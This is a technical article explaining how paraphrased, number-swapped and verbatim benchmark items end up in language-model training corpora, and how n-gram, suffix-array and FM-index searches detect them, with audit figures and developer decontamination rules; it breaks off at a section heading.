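# Finding paraphrased benchmark items in training data with n-gram, stemmed and fuzzy search

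## What is benchmark contamination, and what counts as an altered copy?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to measure what a language model can do. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Readers use that score to estimate how the model would do on similar questions, but the estimate is sound only if the test questions were new to the model.

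That condition is hard to guarantee with current training corpora, the collections of text from which models learn. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Brown Corpus of 1967, with one million tokens, with FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of web text from 2024 with 1.4 trillion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes four models trained on one corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Nobody can read a corpus that large, and benchmark questions get into it by more than one route. Some arrive when a crawler copies a web page where someone has posted them. Others arrive in text that language models write to train other models. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports reworded HumanEval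 tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or altered copies of them, in training data. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, note that the field has no unified definition and define it as the unintended overlap of training and test data. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define it more narrowly as a leak of information that signals the correct answer to at least one test item. Under their definition, a corpus that contains the questions without the answers is generally not contaminated. Most searches cannot make this distinction. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large corpora, checks only the question in question-and-answer benchmarks,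 because an answer may be a single number or option letter that would match almost anywhere. A match therefore shows that the question was in the corpus, but not whether the answer was with it.

### Searching for copies

The usual check is to search the corpus for strings of words that also occur in the test. Its basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Take an invented item in the manner of GSM8K, 28 words long, with the answer $57:

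> A baker prepares 24 rolls each morning. She delivers five to her neighbours and sells the rest for $3 each. How many dollars does she earn each morning?

Counting in words, the first 5-gram is "A baker prepares 24 rolls" and the second is "baker prepares 24 rolls each". A text of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams, so this item has 24 5-grams and 16 13-grams. A document that includes the item verbatim contains all of them. Changing one word changes every n-gram that contains it. If "sells" becomes "sold", only three of the 16 13-grams remain in the copy.

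Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of real copies that the search finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are real copies. Suppose a corpus holds four copies of the baker item, and a search returns two of them along with a page from a bakery's price list. Its recall is two in four and its precision is two in three. That page is a false positive, meaning a match that is not a copy.

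Developers use such searches to decontaminate training data or to audit it. Decontamination removes training text that matches test items. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared the data for the later stages of training with 30 benchmarks and removed samples related to benchmark questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), on a corpus of machine-translated text, describes a controlled experiment in which researchers deleted the whole source document if it shared an n-gram with a benchmark and that n-gram occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. Auditing leaves the corpus unchanged and flags the affected test items. *Infini-gram mini* sorts benchmark entries into clean, suspicious and dirty. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also compared the model's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on versions without the suspect items.

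In decontamination, a false positive removes useful training text, while a missed copy stays in the corpus and the model trains on it. In an audit, neither error harms the corpus, but a missed copy leaves a contaminated benchmark item labeled clean.

An audit that finds no contamination may also have missed some. *MidTool* (2026), which describes a training set for models that operate software tools, audited the finished data with an n-gram matcher. The matcher flagged fewer than 20 candidates, and inspection showed that all were false positives from generic programming documentation that shared phrases with the benchmark. The search therefore had zero precision, but its recall is unknown, so *MidTool* treats the result as a bound on verbatim overlap only. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which reports a sharp rise in contamination within a single month, gives a similar caution about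 its own method of probing models for test items. The training data may still be contaminated where the probe detected no match.

### From the verbatim copy to the shared solution

The kinds of copy below are ordered roughly from identical text to text that shares only its solution with the test item. The order is rough because a copy's wording and content can differ from the original by different amounts.

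**Verbatim copies** repeat the item word for word, perhaps with different line breaks or markup.

**Light alterations** keep the wording apart from formatting, inflection or a few words. The GPT-3 team found by hand that 132 Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, were in the training data in a different format from the one used in the test. Yoneda and colleagues give a case from MMLU, a question on how direct current differs from alternating current. FineWeb-Edu contains nearly the same sentence, completed with the words "in one direction", so that the corpus supplies the answer as well. The baker item in the past tense is a light alteration too:

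> A baker prepared 24 rolls each morning. She delivered five to her neighbours and sold the rest for $3 each. How many dollars did she earn each morning?

Four of the 28 words have changed, all of them verbs, and the answer is still $57.

**Word-for-word synonyms** leave the sentence structure alone and replace individual words with others of similar meaning:

> A baker makes 24 buns each day. She brings five to her friends and sells the remainder for $3 apiece. How many dollars does she make each day?

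Nine words differ here, and each replacement is in the same position as the original word. "Friends" is not strictly a synonym of "neighbours", nor "day" of "morning", but neither substitution changes the calculation.

**Number-swapped copies** keep the wording and change the quantities:

> A baker prepares 36 rolls each morning. She delivers six to her neighbours and sells the rest for $4 each. How many dollars does she earn each morning?

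Only three words have changed, fewer than in the past-tense copy, but the answer is now $120. A model would get the test item wrong if it had only memorised this answer, but right if it had learned the steps (subtract, then multiply). Yoneda and colleagues found a natural example for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The test item is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. A page in FineWeb-Edu has the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed directly by the worked solution.

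**Paraphrases** put the same question in the same language in new words or a new order:

> Every morning a woman bakes two dozen rolls, gives her neighbours five, and charges $3 for each one left. What does she make per day?

The answer is still $57, but the numeral 24 is gone, the baker has become a woman who bakes, and the clauses no longer match those of the original. Yang and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase GSM8K problems in this way, including one about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. They also found paraphrases that nobody had planted. For example, the MATH test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

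**Translations** put the item into another language. For a programming task, this can be another programming language. Yang and colleagues, for example, rewrote HumanEval's Python problems in C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. A translated story problem may share little more than numerals and proper names with the original, and *MultiSynt/MT* warns that simple text-overlap checks can miss such items.

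**Different problems with the same solution** are the altered copies least like the original. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks. The test item is to find the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any unbroken stretch of a string of zeros and ones. A training exercise is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of integers. The two texts share almost no phrases, but replacing each zero with +1 and each one with −1 turns the string problem into the list problem, and a single pass with a running total solves both.

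Spiesberger and colleagues call such a pair semantic duplicates. Their term also covers paraphrases and translations, because they count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They sorted the pairs they found in the training data of the open model Olmo 3 into seven forms, from near-verbatim restatement to "identical algorithm, different problem statement", which was the most common. The list has no separate category for number-swapped copies, perhaps because programming tasks seldom depend on particular quantities.

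### Where researchers disagree

Researchers mostly agree that a reworded or translated test item counts as contamination. Yang and colleagues argued for this in 2023, and Palavalli and colleagues include paraphrase under "noising". *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies an item as direct contamination if it reached the corpus in any form, "verbatim, partially paraphrased, translated, or reformatted". Researchers disagree about whether copies with changed numbers, or different problems that share a solution, also count.

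Several groups count number-swapped copies. Yoneda and colleagues call them template leakage and treat them as a critical form of leakage that exact search overlooks. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, a paper on detecting contamination from a model's output, write the idea as a formula. A variant v of a test item x is the result of a transformation τ that preserves the core content:

v = τ(x), such that f(v) = f(x)

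where f extracts that content. One of their four transformations resamples the numbers, so f has to discard the particular values and keep the structure. For the baker item it would keep something like (a − b) × c, which is the same for 24, 5 and 3 as for 36, 6 and 4.

Angulo and colleagues instead treat a new test item on an old template, with other numbers or renamed characters, as a separate "distributional" type in which no data leaked directly. To tell direct contamination from leakage of the material behind an item, they ask whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. For a number-swapped pair, the answer depends on where the copy came from. Secrecy would have prevented the exposure if someone made a training exercise by changing the numbers in the benchmark's baker item, but not if two textbook authors each wrote their own problem about rolls and neighbours.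 A text search finds the similar passages but doesn't show where they came from.

Yang and colleagues left open whether a problem reworked with new numbers counts as contamination, and they asked the community to debate the question further. Their example comes from GSM8K, where a test problem about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother has a counterpart in the training set about Diane, Alex and Allison, with different numbers and the sentences in another order. They feared that a model trained on such pairs would memorise the solution and fail on problems that don't follow the familiar pattern.

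The argument against counting these copies is that training is meant to give a model practice at types of problem. Palavalli and colleagues do not count "prior task understanding", the ability a model gains from related material outside the test set, as contamination, even though it raises the score. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), a method that gives a model similar solved problems while it reasons, depends on this distinction. Its filter removes near-paraphrases of test questions but keeps structural analogues to use as examples. The filter judges overall text similarity, not whether the answers match, so it removed one problem that has the same figure and almost the same wording as a test question but asks for the exterior angle instead of the interior one.

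The functional criterion of Spiesberger and colleagues is broader than any of these, and it suits some benchmarks better than others. In competitive programming, finding the algorithm is most of the work, so a training item that supplies it gives away much of the solution. In school arithmetic, the same criterion could cover half the exercises in a textbook. Spiesberger and colleagues also acknowledge the more basic objection that developers may want to include every common task in the training data, in which case a good score on familiar problems is not a defect. They reply that developers should then say so. Much of the dispute is about whether a score should show skill at a known type of problem or the ability to handle an unfamiliar one.

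Published contamination figures are hard to compare because papers use terms such as "semantic" loosely. Yoneda and colleagues apply "semantic contamination" to matches that differ from the test item by as little as an inserted comma. *DCR* (2025), a method for scoring contamination, has a "semantic level" that counts a sentence about Kamala Harris losing the 2024 election as contamination of a test sentence that calls Donald Trump the 47th president. Some developers avoid the question of meaning and define contamination by what a program can compute. The tool used for *Olmo 3* (2025) scores only passages of training text that share at least one n-gram with a test item, so it misses paraphrases that share none.

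The choice of definition also changes how precise a search appears to be. If a search returns the passage about the baker with 36 rolls, it has found a real copy by the standard of Liang and colleagues, but a stricter reader would count a false positive, which lowers the precision. Whether the search returns the passage doesn't depend on the definition, so for each kind of search we ask which of the four altered copies it finds: the past-tense one, the one with synonyms, the number-swapped one or the paraphrase.

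## How does a full-text index search a training corpus, and what has exact search found?

An exact search checks whether a string occurs in the corpus character for character. The simplest program would reread the whole corpus for every string, and a single benchmark can supply tens of thousands of strings. Developers can instead build a full-text index of the corpus once, and a program can then look up any phrase without rereading the corpus. The largest such indexes are inverted indexes, suffix arrays or FM-indexes, which differ most in how much disk space they take.

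### Indexing the corpus

An inverted index lists the positions where each word occurs, like the index at the back of a book. In the toy corpus "banana", with letters standing in for words, the index lists b at position 1, a at positions 2, 4 and 6, and n at positions 3 and 5. To find the phrase "ana", the program checks for each position of a whether n occurs one place later and a two places later. Positions 2 and 4 pass and position 6 fails, so the phrase occurs twice. The search engine Elasticsearch uses an index of this kind. Phrases made of common words take longer to find because the program has to compare very long lists.

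A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end, so a text has as many suffixes as characters. A suffix array sorts these suffixes alphabetically and stores only their starting positions. The order for "banana" is shown below, where # marks the end of the text and sorts before every letter.

| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Letter before the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | # | a |
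| 2 | 6 | a# | n |
| 3 | 4 | ana# | n |
| 4 | 2 | anana# | b |
| 5 | 1 | banana# | # |
| 6 | 5 | na# | a |
| 7 | 3 | nana# | a |

The array stores only the column of starting positions, since the program can read the suffixes from the text itself. Every occurrence of "ana" begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other, in rows 3 and 4. To find this block, the program compares "ana" with the suffix in the middle row, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. For a text with a trillion positions, finding the first row of the block takes about 40 comparisons, and finding the last takes about 40 more. The number of rows in the block is the number of occurrences. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a system that uses this structure to search corpora of trillions of tokens.

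The array's drawback is its size. In a text of up to a trillion characters, each position takes five bytes to store and each character takes one, so the array is five times as large as the text. Storing both takes six times the space of the text alone.

The FM-index needs much less space. Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini devised it in 2000, and it is common in genetics. It keeps the last column of the table, the letter before each suffix, which reads "annb#aa". (The suffix in row 5 is the whole text, so no letter comes before it and the end mark is used instead.) This string contains the same letters as the original, but identical letters tend to be next to each other. The index stores a compressed form of it, with short codes for frequent characters, instead of the text.

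The search relies on one property of the table. The second n in the last column is the same n of the original text as the one that begins the second of the suffixes starting with n, and the same holds for every letter and every count. A program can therefore get from any row to the row whose suffix starts one letter earlier in the text:

next row = C(c) + rank(c, i)

Here c is the character in the last column of row i, C(c) is the number of characters in the text that sort before c, and rank(c, i) is the number of times c occurs in the last column through row i. In row 3, for example, c is n. Five characters sort before n, and the n in row 3 is the second in the last column, so the next row is 5 + 2 = 7. The suffix in row 7 is "nana#", which is "ana#" with an n in front.

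To find "ana", the program works backwards from the last letter:

1. The suffixes that start with a are in rows 2 to 4.
2. The letters before them are n, n and b. The two n's are the first and second in the column, so they lead to the first and second suffixes that start with n, in rows 6 and 7. Both start with "na".
3. The letters before these are a and a, the second and third a's in the column. They lead to the second and third suffixes that start with a, in rows 3 and 4. Both start with "ana", so the count is two.

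The program can count matches without knowing where they start. To locate a match, it needs the starting position, but the index can store just a sample of positions, from which the program works out the rest. Suppose the index stores positions for rows 1, 4 and 7. Row 4 gives position 2 directly. Row 3 has no stored position, but one step back in the text leads to row 7, which has position 3, so the suffix in row 3 starts at position 4. The system in *Infini-gram mini* stores every 32nd position.

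*Infini-gram mini* compares the storage needs of the largest known example of each design:

| Design | Example | Text indexed | Index size relative to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted index | Elasticsearch | 35 TB | about 2 times |
| Suffix array | *Infini-gram* | 12 TB | 6 times |
| FM-index | *Infini-gram mini* | 46 TB | 0.44 times |

At these ratios, an FM-index of the 46 terabytes takes about 20 terabytes, and a suffix array would take about 275. Building the FM-index would take 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, or 19 hours on 75 such machines.

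The FM-index is smaller than the suffix array but slower. The suffix array returns a document in milliseconds, while the FM-index has to rebuild the text one character at a time from scattered places on the disk, which takes up to 4.5 seconds for 3,000 characters. Counting the occurrences of a 50-character string is faster, taking 1.7 seconds on the 17-terabyte DCLM-baseline, the largest corpus in the study. The FM-index is also poor at finding documents that contain two given phrases, because it would have to locate every match for both. The original infini-gram handles these searches efficiently.

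### Indexing the benchmark instead

A developer can also index the benchmark instead of the corpus. A benchmark is small enough that a table of all its n-grams fits in memory, so a program can read the corpus once and look up each of the corpus's n-grams in the table.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) used this design in *MixtureVitae* to check an open corpus of 211 billion tokens, mostly permissively licensed text. They standardised the text of each benchmark, which included removing common words such as "the", and split the rest into word 13-grams. They deleted stock phrases such as exam instructions, and every 13-gram that occurred in the benchmark's own training split, to keep only text specific to the test. The table stores each 13-gram as a hash, a short number computed from the text. They then processed all 345,697,271 documents in the corpus in the same way and flagged those with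 enough matches.

To save time, the tool for *Olmo 3* looks up n-grams only at regular intervals. It checks the neighbouring n-grams on both sides only when it finds a match, to see how far the shared passage extends. A long enough copied passage will contain at least one of the tested n-grams, while most documents contain none and take little time to check.

Reading the corpus once suits decontamination, because developers have to process every document before training anyway and only need a list of documents to remove. Even *Infini-gram* used this method, rather than querying a suffix array, to get clean data for its own experiments. It ran an existing filter over RedPajama, an open corpus of 931 million documents, to remove text that overlapped with the evaluation sets of another corpus, the Pile. The filter removed 730,437 documents, of which 614,259 were code from GitHub. It removed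 none of the 476 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but this is weak evidence that those pages were clean. The filter discarded a document only if at least 80% of its 13-grams were in the evaluation sets, and a long page that quotes one test passage would fall far below that threshold.

An index of the corpus suits auditing. It takes more resources to build than an index of the benchmark, but it can be searched for benchmarks published years later without reading the whole corpus again. It also supports searches for strings of any length, while a table of 13-grams supports only 13-gram lookups.

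*Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorisation, used an infini-gram index to clean its training data. Its developers planted chosen texts in the corpus a set number of times, and copies that were already there would have made the counts wrong. For texts of up to 40 tokens, they searched for the whole text. For longer ones, they searched for pieces half as long as the text, starting at every quarter of its length, and removed documents with large overlaps. Most benchmark items are so short that removing every matching document would have discarded too much training data, so the developers dropped the items that already occurred verbatim and kept the documents.

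The two designs also tend to produce different statistics, which are easy to confuse. A scan of the corpus counts documents. Nguyen and colleagues flagged 230 documents for GSM8K, about 0.0001% of the corpus, and called rates of that order negligible. In a separate check, they removed every test item with at least one matching 13-gram, which cut GSM8K from 1,319 items to 1,235, a loss of 6.4%. The second rule was looser, since the scan had required three matches per document, but most of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of documents and the second is a share of test items. A corpus of this size could contain all of a thousand-question benchmark and the matching documents would still be a tiny share of the total, so the share of test items is the relevant figure for judging a score.

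### Contamination of web corpora

*Infini-gram mini* reports the broadest audit that uses an index of the corpus, covering 24 benchmarks. The researchers searched the Pile, a 1.3-terabyte collection from 2020; DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection from a decade of web crawls up to 2022; and Common Crawl's crawls from early 2025. Developers filter and sample such crawls to make training data, so a match in a 2025 crawl means that a future model could learn from the matching text, but doesn't show that any particular model did.

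The researchers used only test sets, and sampled 1,000 entries from any set larger than that. They cut each entry into 50-character windows, one starting at each word, and counted how many occurred in the corpus. They called an entry "dirty" if at least 80% of its windows occurred there, "clean" if fewer than 20% did, and "suspicious" if the share was in between. The baker item from the previous section has 152 characters and gives 20 windows. A thousand items of that length would need 20,000 counts, which would take somewhat under ten hours on DCLM-baseline if run one after another.

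These are the percentages of dirty entries for ten of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
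| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

More than a quarter of the MMLU sample was in DCLM-baseline nearly word for word. Mathematics and programming benchmarks were much less contaminated, though several that had been absent from the older corpora turned up in 2025. AIME 2024 and GPQA could not have been in the older corpora, which were collected before either benchmark was released. The 10% for AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30.

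The SQuAD figure is the highest in the study, but a match may mean only that the corpus contains a Wikipedia article. For reading-comprehension benchmarks, the researchers searched for the passages rather than the questions about them, and SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia. A model trained on the article has some advantage, but it has not necessarily been trained on the test questions.

The rates also vary widely between crawls. From January to February, SQuAD rose from 2.7% to 33.0%, while GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8%. Most of the January GSM8K matches came from a single source, a dataset on Hugging Face that reuses GSM8K problems with deliberate mistakes in the solutions to test whether models can spot errors. Adding or removing one page from a crawl can therefore change whether a benchmark looks contaminated. The January GSM8K figure is also uncertain because the paper's detailed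 counts list 76 dirty entries out of 1,000, which would be 7.6% rather than 5.5%. The paper's latest results are from the February crawl, and the project runs a public bulletin for adding results from new crawls.

The researchers took the rarest window of each dirty entry, retrieved about 850 characters of text around it, and had GPT-4o mini sort the matches into four types. The shares below are percentages of the dirty entries and add up to slightly less than 100.

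| What the corpus contains | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, with the answer as in the benchmark | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| The question without the answer | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Unrelated text (a false positive) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

An MMLU question about the effect of longer credit periods, for example, appears on a web page with its four options and the note "Ans: A". An OpenbookQA question about what a red-tailed hawk is likely to swoop down on appears in a research paper in the Pile, completed with "a gecko". An ARC-Easy question about the best unit for distances between galaxies appears with all its options but no solution. The false positives come from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which is in a commonsense benchmark and also in an unrelated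 list of English sentences.

The search is precise, with 1% to 3% false positives. Palavalli and colleagues define contamination more narrowly, requiring a signal of the correct answer. Under their definition, nearly a third of the dirty entries in the January crawl would not count as contamination. That share may be too high because GPT-4o mini was given only a short extract around one window, which would have left out an answer key at the bottom of a long page.

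The matches got into the corpora in several ways. Some benchmarks were built from questions already on the web. The AIME problems are on the Art of Problem Solving website, and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, consists of public GitHub issues. Other matches came from datasets and quizzes that reuse benchmark items, or from blog posts and papers that quote one as an example. One blogger printed a GPQA question, with permission, to show how hard the test is. In other cases, such as some MMLU questions, the benchmark and the web page simply contain the same material.

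The method's weakness is recall. *Infini-gram mini* states that its search is case-sensitive and exact, so it may miss copies with minor differences in the text. The search misses all four altered copies of the baker item. In the past-tense copy, only four verbs change, but they are so spread out that no stretch of 50 unchanged characters remains between them. None of the 20 windows matches, so the item counts as clean. The copy with synonyms and the paraphrase also have no matching windows. The number-swapped copy has one, "each. How many dollars does she earn each morning?", but with only 5% of windows matching, the item still counts as clean.

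Exact search can miss even a copy with no altered words. The index stores text as raw bytes, so a line break doesn't match a space. If a web page puts each of the baker item's three sentences on its own line, only three of the 20 windows match (15%), and the item again counts as clean. A single line break affects longer items less, because a smaller share of their windows crosses it. Apart from the few false positives, the study's percentages are therefore best read as lower limits on how many test questions the corpora contain.

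### Contamination of selected training data

Exact search has also found whole benchmarks in the smaller, selected datasets that developers usually use to finish training. The *Olmo 3* team searched its data for midtraining, a stage between the main training run and the final tuning, and found complete validation or test splits. Many were in Flan, an older collection that turns benchmark data into exercises by inserting the fields of each item into a template. The text of each field was intact, with template wording in between. The team removed more than 60,000 training examples of the reading benchmark DROP, along with the test items, because it had decided to remove every split of every benchmark it used.

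The search also found all of GSM8K, but a model trained on the cleaned data scored slightly higher on GSM8K than one trained on the contaminated data. The team points to an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the copies were in a format that did not match the test. Scores on DROP and SQuAD fell substantially after the cleaning. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate training data, since the cleaning also removed the training splits.

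Programming benchmarks had the most matches in the *MixtureVitae* corpus. The scan flagged 341,554 documents for HumanEval, which has only 164 tasks. Copies of the benchmark can hardly account for so many. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the overlap to snippets for common coding problems, which large code collections naturally contain. To test whether the overlap affected scores, they removed 169 of MBPP's 500 test items, all of which had a matching 13-gram. The model scored 38% on both the full set and the remaining items. On GSM8K, it scored 53% before removal and 54% after. This suggests that verbatim copies did not inflate the scores, but the comparison does not rule out an effect from paraphrased copies.

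A text filter can also miss verbatim copies, as happened with ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns what. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of its items in the data for the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, where the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. For puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The copies were verbatim apart from formatting and included the solutions. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

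Spiesberger and colleagues think training on these copies of test items probably explains why the model's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement-learning stage. The score had risen from 18% to 28.4% during the preceding stage. They saw no such copies in that stage's data, so they attribute the larger gain to better logical reasoning.

The researchers found the exact copies while looking for reworded items. For each puzzle, they retrieved the ten training examples closest to it in meaning, as measured by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, rather than using a text search.

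The appendix in which Spiesberger and colleagues describe the finding does not explain why the filter let them through. According to *Olmo 3*, the team filtered the data for all stages of final tuning, including reinforcement learning, and removed training examples that contained at least half of a test item's 8-grams. A verbatim copy contains all of them, so the rule should have caught it. The dataset was also small enough to search, since its 483 megabytes would fit in a phone's memory. The fault must therefore lie in how the team applied the filter.

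The report on *Olmo 3* describes two things that could have gone wrong, though nothing shows that either did. To reduce false positives, the team set the filter to ignore generic phrases, chosen by hand for each benchmark. Logic puzzles of this type repeat the same stock sentences about houses and their occupants, and if the filter ignored those, little of a puzzle would be left to match. The other possibility is a software error. The first version of the separate tool for midtraining data failed to remove SQuAD because of an error in preparing the text, which the team noticed and corrected. A similar error in the later filter, or a benchmark missing from its list, would produce no warning, because a filter that fails to load a test set reports no matches, just as it would if the data were clean.

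## How much overlap makes a test item contaminated?

Developers need a rule for deciding how much matching text makes a test item contaminated. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compares the rules of several developers and finds little agreement, even between two reports from OpenAI. The GPT-3 team called an item contaminated if a single n-gram from it was in the training data, with n set between 8 and 13 words for each benchmark. For GPT-4, OpenAI deleted spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character strings from each item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of them matched the training data. For PaLM, a Google model from 2022, the developers required matches for at least 70% of an item's 8-grams. *Infini-gram mini* uses a threshold of 80% of an item's 50-character windows.

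The rules differ most on partial copies. Suppose a web page quotes the first 25 words of a 50-word question and nothing else from it. If the words average five letters, the four rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | What has to match | Verdict on the half-copied item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | one n-gram of 8 to 13 words | contaminated |
| GPT-4 | one of three random 50-character strings | contaminated about three times in four |
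| PaLM | 70% of 8-grams | clean (42% match) |
| *Infini-gram mini* | 80% of 50-character windows | suspicious (about 40% match) |

The GPT-4 rule needs only three lookups per item, but a second run with different random strings can change whether an item counts as contaminated. The GPT-3 rule catches any partial copy that keeps a long enough run of words, and also flags every item that shares a stock phrase of that length with the corpus.

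### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the decontamination methods in nine model releases from seven developers. Every method that the developers named is lexical, which means it compares the text itself rather than what the text means. The n-gram sizes range from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, with 13 for GPT-3, Olmo 3 and two Qwen releases. (The survey doesn't include the filter for Olmo 3's final tuning data, which used 8-grams.) Only Google mentions a semantic method, in its report on Gemini 2.5, without explaining it. Spiesberger and colleagues add that for newer releases, developers either don't mention decontamination or refer readers to older releases.

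The fullest recent account is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report that Anthropic published with the model in November 2025. Anthropic used three filters:

- It removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. A page that quotes only four pairs passes this filter.
- For benchmarks with longer items, it removed documents with more than 40% overlap in 20-grams, counted in tokens.
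- It removed documents that contained canary strings, which are arbitrary strings that benchmark developers insert so that others can recognise and exclude the text.

Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks, but rephrased questions from AIME, the mathematics competition, stayed in the corpus, along with official solutions and answers written by models. Anthropic noticed the problem in the model's output. One question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability in lowest terms. The model wrongly calculated the probability as 27,903/32,768, then wrote that these two numbers add up to 237. They add up to 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer because the true probability is 109/128. The model had probably memorised the answer.

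In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 system card referred readers back to this procedure. The model scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the score.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a check on the answers of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 6*, an outside summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports that the company left out the benchmark MMMU-Pro because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. For SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, the summary describes an automated auditor, a Claude model that compared each proposed repair with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised it. Anthropic then left out the suspect repairs, and the results held up at every cut-off it tried. This check can reveal memorised solutions that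 a text filter missed, but it doesn't show what is in the corpus.

Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) list no section on decontamination in their tables of contents. The Fable 5.1 card gives deduplication and classification as examples of how the training data was cleaned. Anthropic may still remove test items, but outsiders can no longer tell from these sections which rule it applies.

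### How few changes defeat an exact match

A copy of an L-word item can lose all L − n + 1 of its n-grams through very few word changes. Changing every nth word is enough, and the L/n changes this takes, rounded down, are the minimum. In the 28-word baker item, replacing "neighbours" (word 13) with "friends" and "earn" (word 26) with "make" removes all sixteen 13-grams, although the other 26 words are the same. Removing all the 8-grams takes three changes.

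Most writers don't space their changes so evenly, so it is useful to know what happens when the changes fall at random. Suppose each word changes independently with probability p. An n-gram survives only if all n of its words stay the same, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The expected number of survivors is therefore:

(L − n + 1)(1 − p)^n

For an item of 50 words, the formula gives these values:

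| Share of words changed | 8-grams left | 13-grams left | 20-grams left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43 | 38 | 31 |
| 10% | 18.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

These averages make detection look slightly easier than it is, because the surviving n-grams cluster in the same copies. A run of 15 unchanged words contains three 13-grams, while many other copies contain none. With 30% of the words changed, about 11% of copies keep at least one 13-gram and about 60% keep at least one 8-gram. Under the GPT-3 rule, a search would therefore miss most of these copies using 13-grams but find most of them using 8-grams.

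The formula also shows how strict the percentage rules are. On average, a share (1 − p)^n of the n-grams remains unchanged, so PaLM's threshold of 70% for 8-grams corresponds to changes in 4.4% of the words, or about two words in 50. If Anthropic's threshold of 40% refers to the share of a test item's 20-grams, it allows almost the same proportion of changes, 4.5% of the tokens, because its n-grams are longer.

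The four altered copies of the baker item compare with the original as follows:

| Copy | Longest shared run | 8-grams left (of 21) | 13-grams left (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 words | 1 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 5 words | 0 | 0 |
| Number-swapped | 9 words | 3 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 2 words | 0 | 0 |

A search for 13-grams misses all four copies. A search for 8-grams finds the past-tense copy, through "the rest for $3 each. How many dollars", and the number-swapped copy, through the closing question and one other phrase. These two copies keep fewer 8-grams than the formula's predictions of about six and eight because their changes are spread through the text. Every copy counts as clean under the PaLM rule, since at most 14% of the 8-grams match. Every copy also counts as clean under the GPT-4 rule, whichever strings are drawn, because the longest string any copy shares with the original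 is 40 characters, not counting spaces and symbols.

### Judging the rules by their effect on scores

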